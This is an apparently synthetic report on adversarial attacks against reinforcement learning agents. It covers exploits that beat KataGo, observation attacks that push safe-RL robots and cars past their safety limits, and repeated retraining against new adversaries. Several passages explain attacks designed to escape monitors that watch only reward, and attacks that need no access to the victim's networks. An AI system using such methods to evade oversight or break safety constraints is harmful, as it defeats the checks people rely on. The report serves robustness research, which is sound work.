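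The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered over the rest of the board, where KataGo seemed to be far ahead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules, the scattered stones stopped KataGo from counting most of its territory.

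Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under these rules, and that they had switched off its optional features for imitating human conventions. This is their reply to the objection that such a win can look like a technicality, since human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of the 250 games they checked. After its final move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

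The adversary's network predicted the final scores to within about two points, while KataGo was typically off by more than 200. The adversary's network also needs only about one forty-eighth of the computation per position. That a small network could evaluate these positions well after training on them suggests that KataGo's errors came from too little training on them, rather than an inability to learn them. KataGo could also avoid the trap with very little search, and the adversary could not exploit it at 32 visits or more.

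Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which found a different weakness that was much harder to remove. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and captured them. This cyclic attack also worked on the original KataGo, which could pass early.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
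| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates come from too few games to distinguish them, but the fall from 97.3% is clear. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before, so nothing in its evaluation led it to avoid forming the ring.

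In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains the error. Rings are very rare in self-play, and a rule of thumb that usually predicts whether a group will survive fails for them. The network seems to have learned something like this rule from ordinary groups and applied it to rings. Wu adds that these shapes can fool people too, but people usually understand the idea after a few examples.

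### What the attacks cost

Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. That is at most 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, because the estimate for KataGo is a lower bound. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The passing adversary took only 20 days, or 0.13%. Both attacks used much less computing than training the victim, but an attacker on a small budget could not easily pay for the cyclic attack.

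Most of that money would go on running the victim, KataGo, whose deep searches in the later games were expensive. The cyclic adversary needed only about a million training games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on.

Once the adversary had found the weakness, exploiting it became very easy. One of the paper's authors, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, then the strongest on a public Go server. The expert also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The attack worked by hand against KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, both at 100,000 visits.

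The adversary itself adapted less well to unfamiliar programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are far below its results against KataGo, though even the best human players almost never beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so many of its predictions were wrong. People have since used the attack against several other programs, including FineArt and Golaxy, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

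The expert did not need access to the victim's network or years of computing, so keeping a system private does not necessarily protect it from attacks discovered on a similar public one.

### A champion that loses to beginners

The cyclic adversary is bad at Go. A novice co-author of the paper beat it by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. Wang and colleagues also put it on a public server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. The adversary predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which may have weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of those opponents would have helped much, since their adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

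So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and many humans beat the adversary. Results of this kind are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no single scale of playing strength can represent them. The Elo system, the usual scale for chess and Go, gives each player a rating $R$ and predicts that

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. Wang and colleagues rated KataGo at around 4,500 with 512 visits, when the best human was rated 3,845, and KataGo is stronger still with 4,096 visits. The adversary's results against KataGo would therefore give it a rating above 5,100, and a player with that rating should almost never lose to a novice.

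The robots show a similar cycle. The adversary beats the runner, the runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner, and the blindfolded runner beats the adversary.

A developer who held a tournament and then tested the agent only against the top finishers would therefore probably leave out the cyclic adversary, because it would finish near the bottom. Non-transitivity also distinguishes exploiting an opponent from playing better overall. A stronger Go program trained with less compute would also have beaten KataGo, but Wang and colleagues say they would have hesitated to call that an attack.

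KataGo breaks no safety rule when it loses a ring of stones, so its defeats are not evidence about safety violations. They do make it less plausible that only a highly skilled opponent could cause trouble for a highly skilled agent. An opponent whose goal is to cause violations may need even less skill, since it does not have to win the game.

### Whether greater skill brings robustness

Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as the players improve. Beginners can beat one another in cycles, but at the top the stronger player should nearly always win. Wang and colleagues treat their results as evidence against relying on this, since their adversary beat KataGo, which plays far above the top human level. Czarnecki's claim could still hold among strong players, because the adversary is not a strong player. But then it doesn't imply that a strong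 player will beat a weak one that has found a specific flaw.

Skill helps against crude attacks. An early version of KataGo without search lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. The strongest network, also without search, did better, but one simple attack, playing random moves around the edge of the board, still won 45% of games when KataGo played Black. When it searched with four or more visits, KataGo was largely safe from all the crude attacks.

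More search also helps against the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues ran longer searches on ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, and at 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. These positions came from games against an earlier adversary that had trained only against shallow searches. The fully trained adversary set traps that were harder to detect. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in games where KataGo searched less. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions that it had lost at a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

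Play that looks perfect can contain such gaps even in much simpler games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studies Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough for a computer to determine the correct move in every position. Programs trained in the same general way as KataGo played very well overall but persistently failed at some rare, decisive moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exploiters trained against frozen agents in the fighting game Street Fighter. Agents trained with two-player methods were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained on the single-player game, but no method reliably produced unexploitable play.

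A match in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how much more an exploit can achieve than skill. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강성전 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone advantage and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He seems to have won the second game by ordinary good play, using an opening that left KataGo little room to catch up. The expert using the cyclic attack could instead give a KataGo-based program a nine-stone advantage and still win, although the program and time limits were different.

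Ke Jie, an eight-time world Go champion, made a similar point in a livestream reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. This was a remark, not a test, and Ke credited the idea to research that used very weak programs to beat strong ones.

The Go programs that first lost to the cyclic attack all used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and may struggle with a ring that spans much of it. Transformers might avoid this weakness because they can compare distant points directly. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues added transformer layers to a convolutional network. On 24 games from the original attack, this lowered their measure of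 the probability that the attack succeeds from 70.44% to 23.91%. Their networks had learned from human games rather than self-play. The 24 games were also recordings of an adversary trained against KataGo, so the test doesn't show what an adversary trained against the new network would find.

*Adversarial policies in Go* describes a self-play program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network and was trained almost to superhuman strength. The original cyclic attack still worked on it. KataGo gained official support for transformers in July 2026, and the first of these networks joined its self-play training in August. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against them.

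## Opponents and attackers that aim at the safety constraint

The simulated robots and Go programs failed by losing. There is much less research on whether an attacker can make an agent break a safety constraint. In that research, the attacker usually alters what the victim observes rather than acting as an ordinary opponent. A few studies concern teams in which some members behave badly. Research on driving comes closest to this report's question, because the attacker has only the ordinary actions of another road user, like the driver at the junction.

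An attack on observations can make the victim act as though it were in a different situation, whereas an opponent has to actually create that situation. A policy that breaks its constraint when its sensors are wrong could therefore still be safe against every opponent. Attacks on observations are evidence about opponents only when they reveal a property of the policy itself, such as a small margin below its safety limit.

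### Policies with no room to spare

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, since otherwise it would be the best safe policy. They prove that when tempting policies exist, the best safe policy has an expected cost equal to the limit.

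This is because an agent can always trade unused allowance for reward. When the driver rushes 20% of the time and the cost limit is the usual 0.05, an agent that enters 15% of the time has a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.29. Always entering earns 0.80 at a cost of 0.20. If the agent switches to always entering on 2 occasions out of 17, its cost rises to exactly 0.05 and its reward to 0.35. It then enters 25% of the time overall, which is the policy the standard training method finds.

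Such a policy breaks its constraint if anything raises its cost, and a driver who rushes 21% of the time is enough. This part of the argument applies to both opponents and faulty sensors. If breaking the constraint earns no extra reward, the theorem does not apply and the agent may have a margin, though it can be small. For example, the agent that always enters against the 4% driver has a margin of 0.01.

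Liu and colleagues also conclude that an attacker that tricks the best safe policy into getting more reward must also make it break the safety constraint, because no policy within the limit gets more reward than this one. The attacker so doesn't need to know what the safety rule is.

This second conclusion doesn't carry over to opponents. False observations change the agent's behaviour but not the environment, so the agent still follows some policy in the original problem, and the theorem covers every such policy. A new opponent changes the problem itself. If the driver at the junction starts to yield every time, the agent that enters 25% of the time earns 0.40 instead of 0.35, and its cost falls to zero.

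To test both ideas, Liu and colleagues attacked simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" trained under a constraint with the multiplier method. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for speed but must stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that is wider than the region it may enter. The attackers could use the victim's networks, including its learned estimates of future reward and cost. They could change each number in its observations by at most 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots.

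| Task | No attack | Attack that raises cost | Attack that raises reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | reward 561, cost 0.2 | reward 625, cost 184.0 | reward 625, cost 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | reward 346, cost 0 | reward 340, cost 79.0 | reward 359, cost 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | reward 703, cost 1.3 | reward 693, cost 65.6 | reward 714, cost 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | reward 447, cost 1.3 | reward 248, cost 38.6 | reward 296, cost 89.2 |
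| Drone-Circle | reward 707, cost 4.6 | reward 153, cost 24.1 | reward 122, cost 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | reward 187, cost 4.5 | reward 186, cost 67.4 | reward 232, cost 80.6 |

An attack that pushed the agent towards higher reward raised the safety cost about as much as one that targeted the cost directly, and clearly more in three tasks. Liu and colleagues describe this attack as stealthy because someone who monitored only the reward would see nothing wrong. This was true in four of the six tasks, but in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle the reward collapsed, so someone monitoring it would have noticed.

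Without an attack, the victims had costs close to zero, but they may still have been operating close to the safety limit, because the cost counts only the steps on which the robot exceeds it. For example, a car driving just under the speed limit has a cost of zero but almost no room for error.

### Attacks that lower reward can miss violations

Liu and colleagues also tried an attack from ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the victim's actions as much as possible at each step. It lowered reward effectively but was poor at causing violations. In Car-Circle it increased violations less than random noise did. They suggest that an agent doing badly at its task may stay away from the dangerous regions. Restricting the attack to moments when the agent was already at risk caused more violations.

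This is experimental support for the lesson of the hold-or-back-off game, that an agent's losses are a poor guide to its violations.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a driving agent's reward usually mixes safety with speed and comfort, so an adversary that minimises this reward may make the ride slow or jerky without causing a crash. They instead trained an adversary that is rewarded only when the agent crashes. It alters the agent's observations as the agent turns left across oncoming traffic in a simulator.

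One victim, SAC-Lag, was trained with the SAC algorithm and a safety constraint. When not attacked, it completed every turn. The adversary made it crash in 1.4% of turns with the smallest changes to its observations, 83% with medium changes and 92% with the largest. At the medium level, its average speed rose slightly, from 13.1 to 13.6 metres per second, so its driving looked more efficient even though it usually crashed.

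SAC without the constraint crashed in 0.6%, 65% and 94% of turns, so the constraint gave no visible protection against this adversary. This like-for-like comparison does not support the claim by Fan, Wei and colleagues that constrained methods are somewhat more resistant than ordinary ones.

The adversary could also plan. The crashes came around 15 to 20 steps into the turn, after several small nudges that each did little harm. *TCRL* (2026) reports a related result for attacks whose disturbances are linked from one step to the next. An agent trained to resist a cost-maximising attack did very well against that attack but still had a relatively high safety cost under the linked disturbances.

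### Attackers without access to the controller

Most of these attackers could read the victim's networks, which few real attackers can do. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching environment to experiment in. The attacker used these to build models of the task and of what safe behaviour avoids. It never queried the victim during preparation, but it could read and alter the victim's observations during the attack.

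At the largest changes tested, the average cost per episode rose from 0.1 to 257 in Car-Run, from 0 to 256 in Drone-Run and from 1.1 to 125 in Car-Circle. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the victim went from almost never speeding to speeding on about 12 steps per episode, or around 1% of a full episode. Its reward fell only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7.

Random noise accounts for part of these results, because some of these controllers are fragile even without an intelligent attacker. In 3 of the 15 combinations of task and attack strength, the attack did no better than noise of the same size. At a medium strength in Drone-Run, noise alone produced a cost of 129, about twice what the attack produced.

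A test on a small physical robot separates the two better. The robot had learned to drive round an indoor track while exceeding its speed limit on at most 5% of steps. The attack made it leave the track in 17 of 19 runs, but it never left in 5 runs with random noise or 20 runs with no attack. Fan, Jiang and colleagues changed the numbers that the vision system passed to the controller rather than altering what was in front of the camera, so the test assumes the attacker has already broken into the robot's software.

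An attack guided by the victim's estimate of future cost did worse, with 3 exits in 10 runs. This estimate was nearly flat well inside the safe region and gave the attack little guidance there, so the attack mainly reduced the throttle. This flatness may also explain why Liu and colleagues' reward-raising attack often outperformed the cost-raising one, since reward usually varies everywhere.

Keeping the particular controller secret did not help much either. Recordings of a different safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim, with a median cost ratio of 1.03. Similarly, a human expert used the cyclic attack on Go programs that the adversary had never trained against.

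Fan, Jiang and colleagues also found some evidence that a safety margin protects against attacks. In Car-Run, cars trained with another constrained method, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward. They had no violations under small and medium attacks, and a cost of 29 to 68 under the largest, compared with 257 for the faster car. The cars differed in training method as well as speed, so the margin may not fully explain the difference.

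### Compromised teammates

An attacker that controls part of a team is closer to an opponent, because the other members see the world correctly and have to respond to what their teammates do. Zhu and colleagues studied such attacks on teams trained with four safe multi-agent methods (MACPO, MAPPO-Lag, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag). Their attacks still altered observations, but only those of a few randomly chosen members. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the team's policies, its learned cost estimates and the state of the environment.

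The attack searches for the actions by the compromised members that would most raise the team's predicted cost, even if the other members did their best to compensate. It then alters the compromised members' observations to make them take those actions. The table gives results for a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, with cost totalled across the team.

| Method and number of compromised agents | No attack | Random noise | Targeted attack |
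|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO, two | reward 526.3, cost 66.1 | reward 504.6, cost 107.2 | reward 544.8, cost 126.4 |
| MACPO, three | reward 526.3, cost 66.1 | reward 497.4, cost 128.8 | reward 537.6, cost 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag, two | reward 618.7, cost 0 | reward 621.5, cost 0 | reward 634.7, cost 10.7 |
| MAPPO-Lag, three | reward 618.7, cost 0 | reward 597.4, cost 0 | reward 626.6, cost 21.4 |

Monitoring reward alone would miss every targeted attack in the table, because the average reward rose each time. Zhu and colleagues recommend also comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one.

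For MACPO with two compromised agents, random noise alone produced about two thirds of the rise in cost. With three, noise did almost as much damage as the targeted attack, whose only advantage was keeping the reward up. MAPPO-Lag had no safety cost under noise, so its rise to 21.4 comes entirely from an attack designed around its policy. The MAPPO-Lag result is therefore the better evidence that a policy can pass a noise test and still fail against an attacker that searches for its weaknesses.

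Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the damage, and this bound grows with the square of the number of compromised agents. For MACPO, the measured damage grew much more slowly, with cost increases of 40, 60 and 64 for one, two and three compromised agents. The bound is therefore a poor predictor of how the damage grows as an attacker takes over more of a team.

They also suggest that safety constraints may make a team easier to attack, because agents that rely on one another to stay within a shared limit become predictable. This is plausible, but all four methods they attacked use constraints, so they have no unconstrained team for comparison.

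The team total includes the costs of the compromised agents, so it can rise without any agent with correct observations breaking its own limit. Such a breach would be the closest parallel to an agent facing a hostile opponent. Zhu and colleagues describe two earlier attacks on teams. AMI takes direct control of one member, and Wolfpack attacks the members that help the first target. Both are evaluated mainly by lost reward, so there is very little evidence on how a hostile teammate can affect safety.

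### Adversarial drivers

Driving is the closest match to the question, because a collision is a safety failure and another car can cause one just by the way it drives. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, trained two cars to cross a T-junction in the simulator CARLA using camera images. They froze both cars' policies and trained a third, attacking car against one of them, for about a fifth as many steps as the first two had trained. The attacker could not see the other cars' camera images or read their networks.

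They trained two versions of the third car. Both earned reward for speed and for leaving the road, but only one also earned a large reward for collisions. The table shows average error rates over 50 test episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Error | No adversary | Adversary rewarded for collisions | Adversary not rewarded for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First victim hits a car | 0 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
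| Second victim hits a car | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| First victim hits an object | 0.02 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Second victim hits an object | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| First victim leaves its lane | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Second victim leaves its lane | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

Both adversaries made the cars less safe, and the weakness appeared in more than one victim. The adversary with no reward for collisions caused more of them than the collision-seeking one. Sharif and Marijan explain that its erratic driving gave the victims views they had not seen in training, and that some of the collisions were between the two victims. They also note that episodes with the collision-seeking car ended early after a crash, which left less time to record further errors. That car's training also had not settled after 101 episodes. The result is therefore weak evidence that training an adversary to seek collisions is an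 ineffective way to cause them.

The experiment also lacks the control that made the robot study by Gleave and colleagues so informative. It compares a junction with an adversary to one without. A third car that drove erratically without having trained against the victims might have caused just as many crashes. The result shows that these cars were unsafe around an unfamiliar driver, but not how many of the crashes were due to the driver's adaptation.

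Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar design on a simulated highway. Their victim learned to drive among cars that followed fixed rules for keeping distance and changing lanes. An adversary then trained against the frozen victim and reduced its reward. But the victim also earned reward for speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, so the fall in reward could mean more crashes or just slower driving. They say the adversary caused many collisions but give no collision rate.

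In both studies, the victims learned from penalties in their reward and had no separate limit on safety cost, so the results are about collisions and only indirectly about constraints.

### Keeping the adversary from ramming

An adversarial driver that rams the victim mostly causes collisions that the victim could not have avoided. Researchers learn little about the victim's policy from these collisions, so they limit the actions the driver can take or the reward it gets for them.

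Srinivasan and colleagues limit the adversary through its reward. It earns 1 if only the victim crashes and 0.5 if both crash, and it loses 1 if it crashes alone. This discourages ramming but does not rule it out. Suppose a manoeuvre makes the victim crash alone with probability $p$ and otherwise causes no crash. Ramming that always makes both crash earns 0.5, so it is the better choice whenever $p$ is below one half. The reward therefore still favours ramming against a good driver, who seldom crashes because of such a manoeuvre.

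An earlier solution was to reward the adversary for restraint. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) trained an adversary that disturbed a car's own steering and acceleration on an empty road. An adversary rewarded only for the car's losses nearly always pushed as hard as it could. The car then became too cautious, or learned to handle little beyond that one predictable disturbance. A bonus for staying below full strength gave the adversary an incentive to find the smallest disturbance that would still cause a failure.

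*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) places the most elaborate limits on its attackers. Its driving planner comes with a world model, a network that has learned from recorded human driving to predict how the surrounding traffic will move. The method turns this model into the adversary by labelling one or two surrounding cars as attackers and training the model to make them reduce the planner's score. The attackers must build their movements from the same learned set of motions as ordinary traffic, and the method also selects attackers for realism. It measures how much one attacker contributes by replaying the scene with that car driving normally and comparing the results.

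Nie and colleagues tested the adversary on seven planners, most of which it had not trained against. The average driving score fell from 70.24 to 67.46, and every planner lost points. On average, the progress score fell by 4.6 points and the score for keeping a safe time to collision by 3.6, but the collision-avoidance score fell by only 0.4. Two of the planners avoided collisions better than they had in normal traffic.

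The adversary mostly obstructed the planners and caused some close calls. These planners may be fairly safe among plausible drivers, however hostile. But the adversary was also rewarded for holding the planner up, which is probably easier than causing a crash, so a version trained only to cause collisions might have found more of them. The realism limits also matter, because more aggressive searches caused more disruption but made the cars move less realistically and crash into other traffic more often.

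Nie and colleagues then froze the adversary and trained a new planner against it, with limits on the planner's rate of safety violations. The adversary lowered the new planner's score by 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 for the original. But the new planner's collision score fell by 1.8 points from a higher starting level, compared with 0.9 for the original. The method runs for only one round, so the adversary never responds to the improved planner during training.

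### Constraints in competitive play

The most direct experiment would be to train an agent under a safety constraint in a competitive game, freeze it, and then train an opponent solely to raise the agent's safety cost through ordinary moves. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Fan, Wei and colleagues trained an adversary to raise a constrained victim's safety cost, but it acted through the victim's sensors rather than through ordinary moves. Sharif and Marijan's adversary acted through its own driving, but its victims were not trained under a safety constraint.

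Theory is further along than experiment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) formulates a constrained zero-sum game and distinguishes an adversary that attacks safety from one that attacks performance, although the adversary represents outside disturbances. Ganguly and colleagues describe their 2026 paper as the first, to their knowledge, on safety-constrained learning under explicit adversarial dynamics. Its experiments used the small pole-balancing and pendulum tasks described earlier.

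*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. In its game, simulated four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, and the robot that was closing faster is at fault for the collision. This rule is another way to deal with ramming, since an opponent that charges the victim loses. The opponent has to lure the victim into falling, leaving the field or charging instead.

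Wu and colleagues compared their safety-filter method with eight existing methods of safe reinforcement learning. They warn that a policy that stays within its cost budget against its training opponents may exceed that budget against a new one. In trials against a person, a robot trained with a limit on expected cost collided with the person. Robots whose training episodes had ended at each violation ran off the field in one case and fell over in another. These are single examples, and the person was trying to win.

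Their main measure is the net win rate of the strongest opponent in the tournament, meaning its share of wins minus its share of losses. This opponent had not trained against the frozen robot, so the measure probably understates how exploitable the robot is. It also counts a safety violation as one more way to lose. If some opponent makes the robot violate a rule in a fraction $c$ of games, that opponent wins at least $c$ of them and loses at most $1-c$, so its net win rate $W$ is at least $2c-1$. Turned round, this gives

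$$c\le\frac{1+W}{2}.$$

If no opponent can win more often than it loses against a robot, then $W\le 0$ for every opponent. The inequality still allows some opponent to make the robot break a safety rule in half of their games.

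## Whether retraining against known exploits stops new ones

A developer who discovers an adversarial policy can train the agent further against that policy, which researchers call adversarial training. Lauffer and colleagues define it the same way they define an attack, in which an adversary learns to lower the victim's reward, except that the victim also learns.

Suppose a developer has retrained an agent $n$ times, against adversaries $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ in turn. Let $F(\pi_n,\mu)$ be how often the opponent $\mu$ makes the resulting agent fail, and let $\varepsilon$ be a failure rate the developer can accept. The developer might claim that the agent resists the latest adversary, that it resists the earlier ones, or that it resists any new one:

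$$F(\pi_n,\mu_n)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \max_{i<n}F(\pi_n,\mu_i)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \max_{\mu\in M}F(\pi_n,\mu)\le\varepsilon .$$

A developer can test resistance to known adversaries by playing the agent against them, because they are fixed opponents. Resistance to new adversaries covers every opponent in $M$, and the practical test is to train a new adversary against the agent $\pi_n$. If this adversary wins often, the agent is not resistant to new adversaries. Rare wins are inconclusive, because the agent may be robust or the adversary may have needed more training or a different starting point.

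### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained two copies of the runner from the blocking game. The first played only against the adversary, and the second played against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random in each episode. Both kinds of retraining cut the adversary's wins from nearly nine games in ten to about one in ten. But the first copy lost the ability to play against a normal blocker, and the second lost 57% of its games against one, up from 48% before retraining.

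They then trained a new adversary against each retrained copy of the runner, and both new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. The original adversary made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. Retraining therefore seems to have stopped the runner from falling when it sees a contorted opponent, but not to have taught it to get past one safely. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so this weakness probably existed before retraining.

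This was a single round of retraining in a single game.

### Practising hand-made positions

KataGo's developer began retraining the program in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack. About 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. This share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variants. KataGo played both sides of these games, so it trained on the positions without playing against the adversary.

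Retraining worked well against the original adversary. A network released in May 2023 beat it in 94.1% of games without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack's project website. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. When they trained that adversary further against the retrained program, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The further training took 8% as much computing as the defence.

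The 92% figure comes with no statement of how much KataGo searched. The table shows how new cyclic adversaries performed at known levels of search. Each was trained against a KataGo network that had already been trained to defend against the attack. The last column compares the total computing that went into the adversary, including its earlier versions, with the total that went into KataGo.

| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search | Adversary's share of KataGo's compute |
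|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |

In February 2024 the developer added positions to KataGo's training data from the adversary that had beaten the December network. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. A new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a larger and more oblong ring, won 75% of its games. Its win rate was still rising when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it.

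The adversaries were trained differently, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. All three win rates are also below the 97% that the original adversary achieved against the original KataGo. But after 17 months of training, KataGo was still losing most of its games to a new version of the same attack.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not involve rings. They trained an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack, against the December 2023 network. The adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones needlessly. KataGo needed to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prohibited this, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survived.

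This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, using 6% of KataGo's compute. KataGo had trained under the repetition rule and received information about which moves the rule prohibited. Its developer later found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so this weakness probably also predated the retraining. After KataGo trained against the gift attack, the attack won none of 200 games.

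### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer devoted only a small share of training to the attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried harder to fix attacks until none were left. Starting from the original KataGo, they retrained the defender against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the new defender, and repeated this for nine rounds.

In each defence round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so games against the adversary supplied about 10% of the training data. In preliminary tests, a much larger share often weakened the defender's ordinary play, and a much smaller one slowed its progress against the adversary.

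A defence round ended when the defender's win rate stopped improving. An attack round ended when the adversary won most of its games against a defender using a chosen amount of search, or when it used up its training budget. Attacks came to need so much training that they ended more and more often because the budget ran out. The first two adversaries reached defenders using 1,024 visits, but those in the sixth and eighth rounds never got past 16. The defender therefore spent some of the later rounds practising against weak opponents.

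The defender learned to resist the adversaries it had met. With 256 visits, each version soon won more than 95% of its games against its latest adversary, though rarely all of them. With at least 16 visits, it typically beat all the earlier adversaries too. Tseng and colleagues think this is partly because the defender's training data still included games from every previous round, which they had not planned. The runner that trained only against its adversary saw no normal play during that training.

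The final defender remained vulnerable to new adversaries. The ninth adversary, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had trained only against defenders using up to 512 visits.

The ninth adversary had developed alongside the defender, which an outside attacker could not do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a fresh adversary against only the final defender, again starting from the version that predated the cyclic attack. It still found a cyclic attack and won 81% of games against the defender at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. The adversary's slightly larger search, at 600 visits, does not explain its success, because it still won more than half of its games with 64 visits. Without any search, it won 13%.

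### How much protection the defender gained

The fresh adversary won only 4% of games when the final defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Another fresh adversary, which started from the fully trained cyclic one, won 91% when the defender searched 512 positions per move and 5% when it searched 4,096. Both adversaries had stopped improving. The low win rates at 4,096 are the best evidence that retraining helped, since the original KataGo lost almost every game at that setting. An outsider with access only to the finished program might need far more computing to beat it at that level.

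However, an adversary that stops improving does not prove that the defender is safe. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred days of computing, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. In this case, the ninth adversary had already shown that such a strategy existed.

More search also helped less than it normally does in Go. Tseng and colleagues compared how much search each defender needed to beat its strongest adversary with how much it needed to beat a copy of itself that used 512 visits. The defenders needed more search to beat the adversary, although it would have been a much weaker player than the copy in an ordinary game.

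Some of the new attacks were harder for people to use. The Go expert who had carried out the original attack by hand needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new cyclic attacks against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The gift attack worked by hand only when KataGo hardly searched. But the attack with the larger ring succeeded on the third attempt against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

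Nine rounds of retraining made the defender slightly weaker at ordinary Go. Its estimated rating at 4,096 visits fell by 107 Elo points, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games, but it was still far stronger than any human.

### Attacker compute as a share of defender compute

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's robustness by the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats it at a given rate while using no more search than the agent. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this, because someone else might find an attack that needs less. Even without an experiment, we know that a 50% win rate never needs more than the compute used to train the agent, because a copy of the agent wins half of its games against the original.

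A figure such as 5% depends heavily on what the defender's total includes. The final defender's total is about 28,300 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day.

| Part of the final defender's total | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Training the original KataGo | 21,681 |
| Training the original cyclic adversary | 2,223 |
| Training the adversaries of rounds one to eight | 4,109 |
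| Retraining the defender in all nine rounds | 282 |

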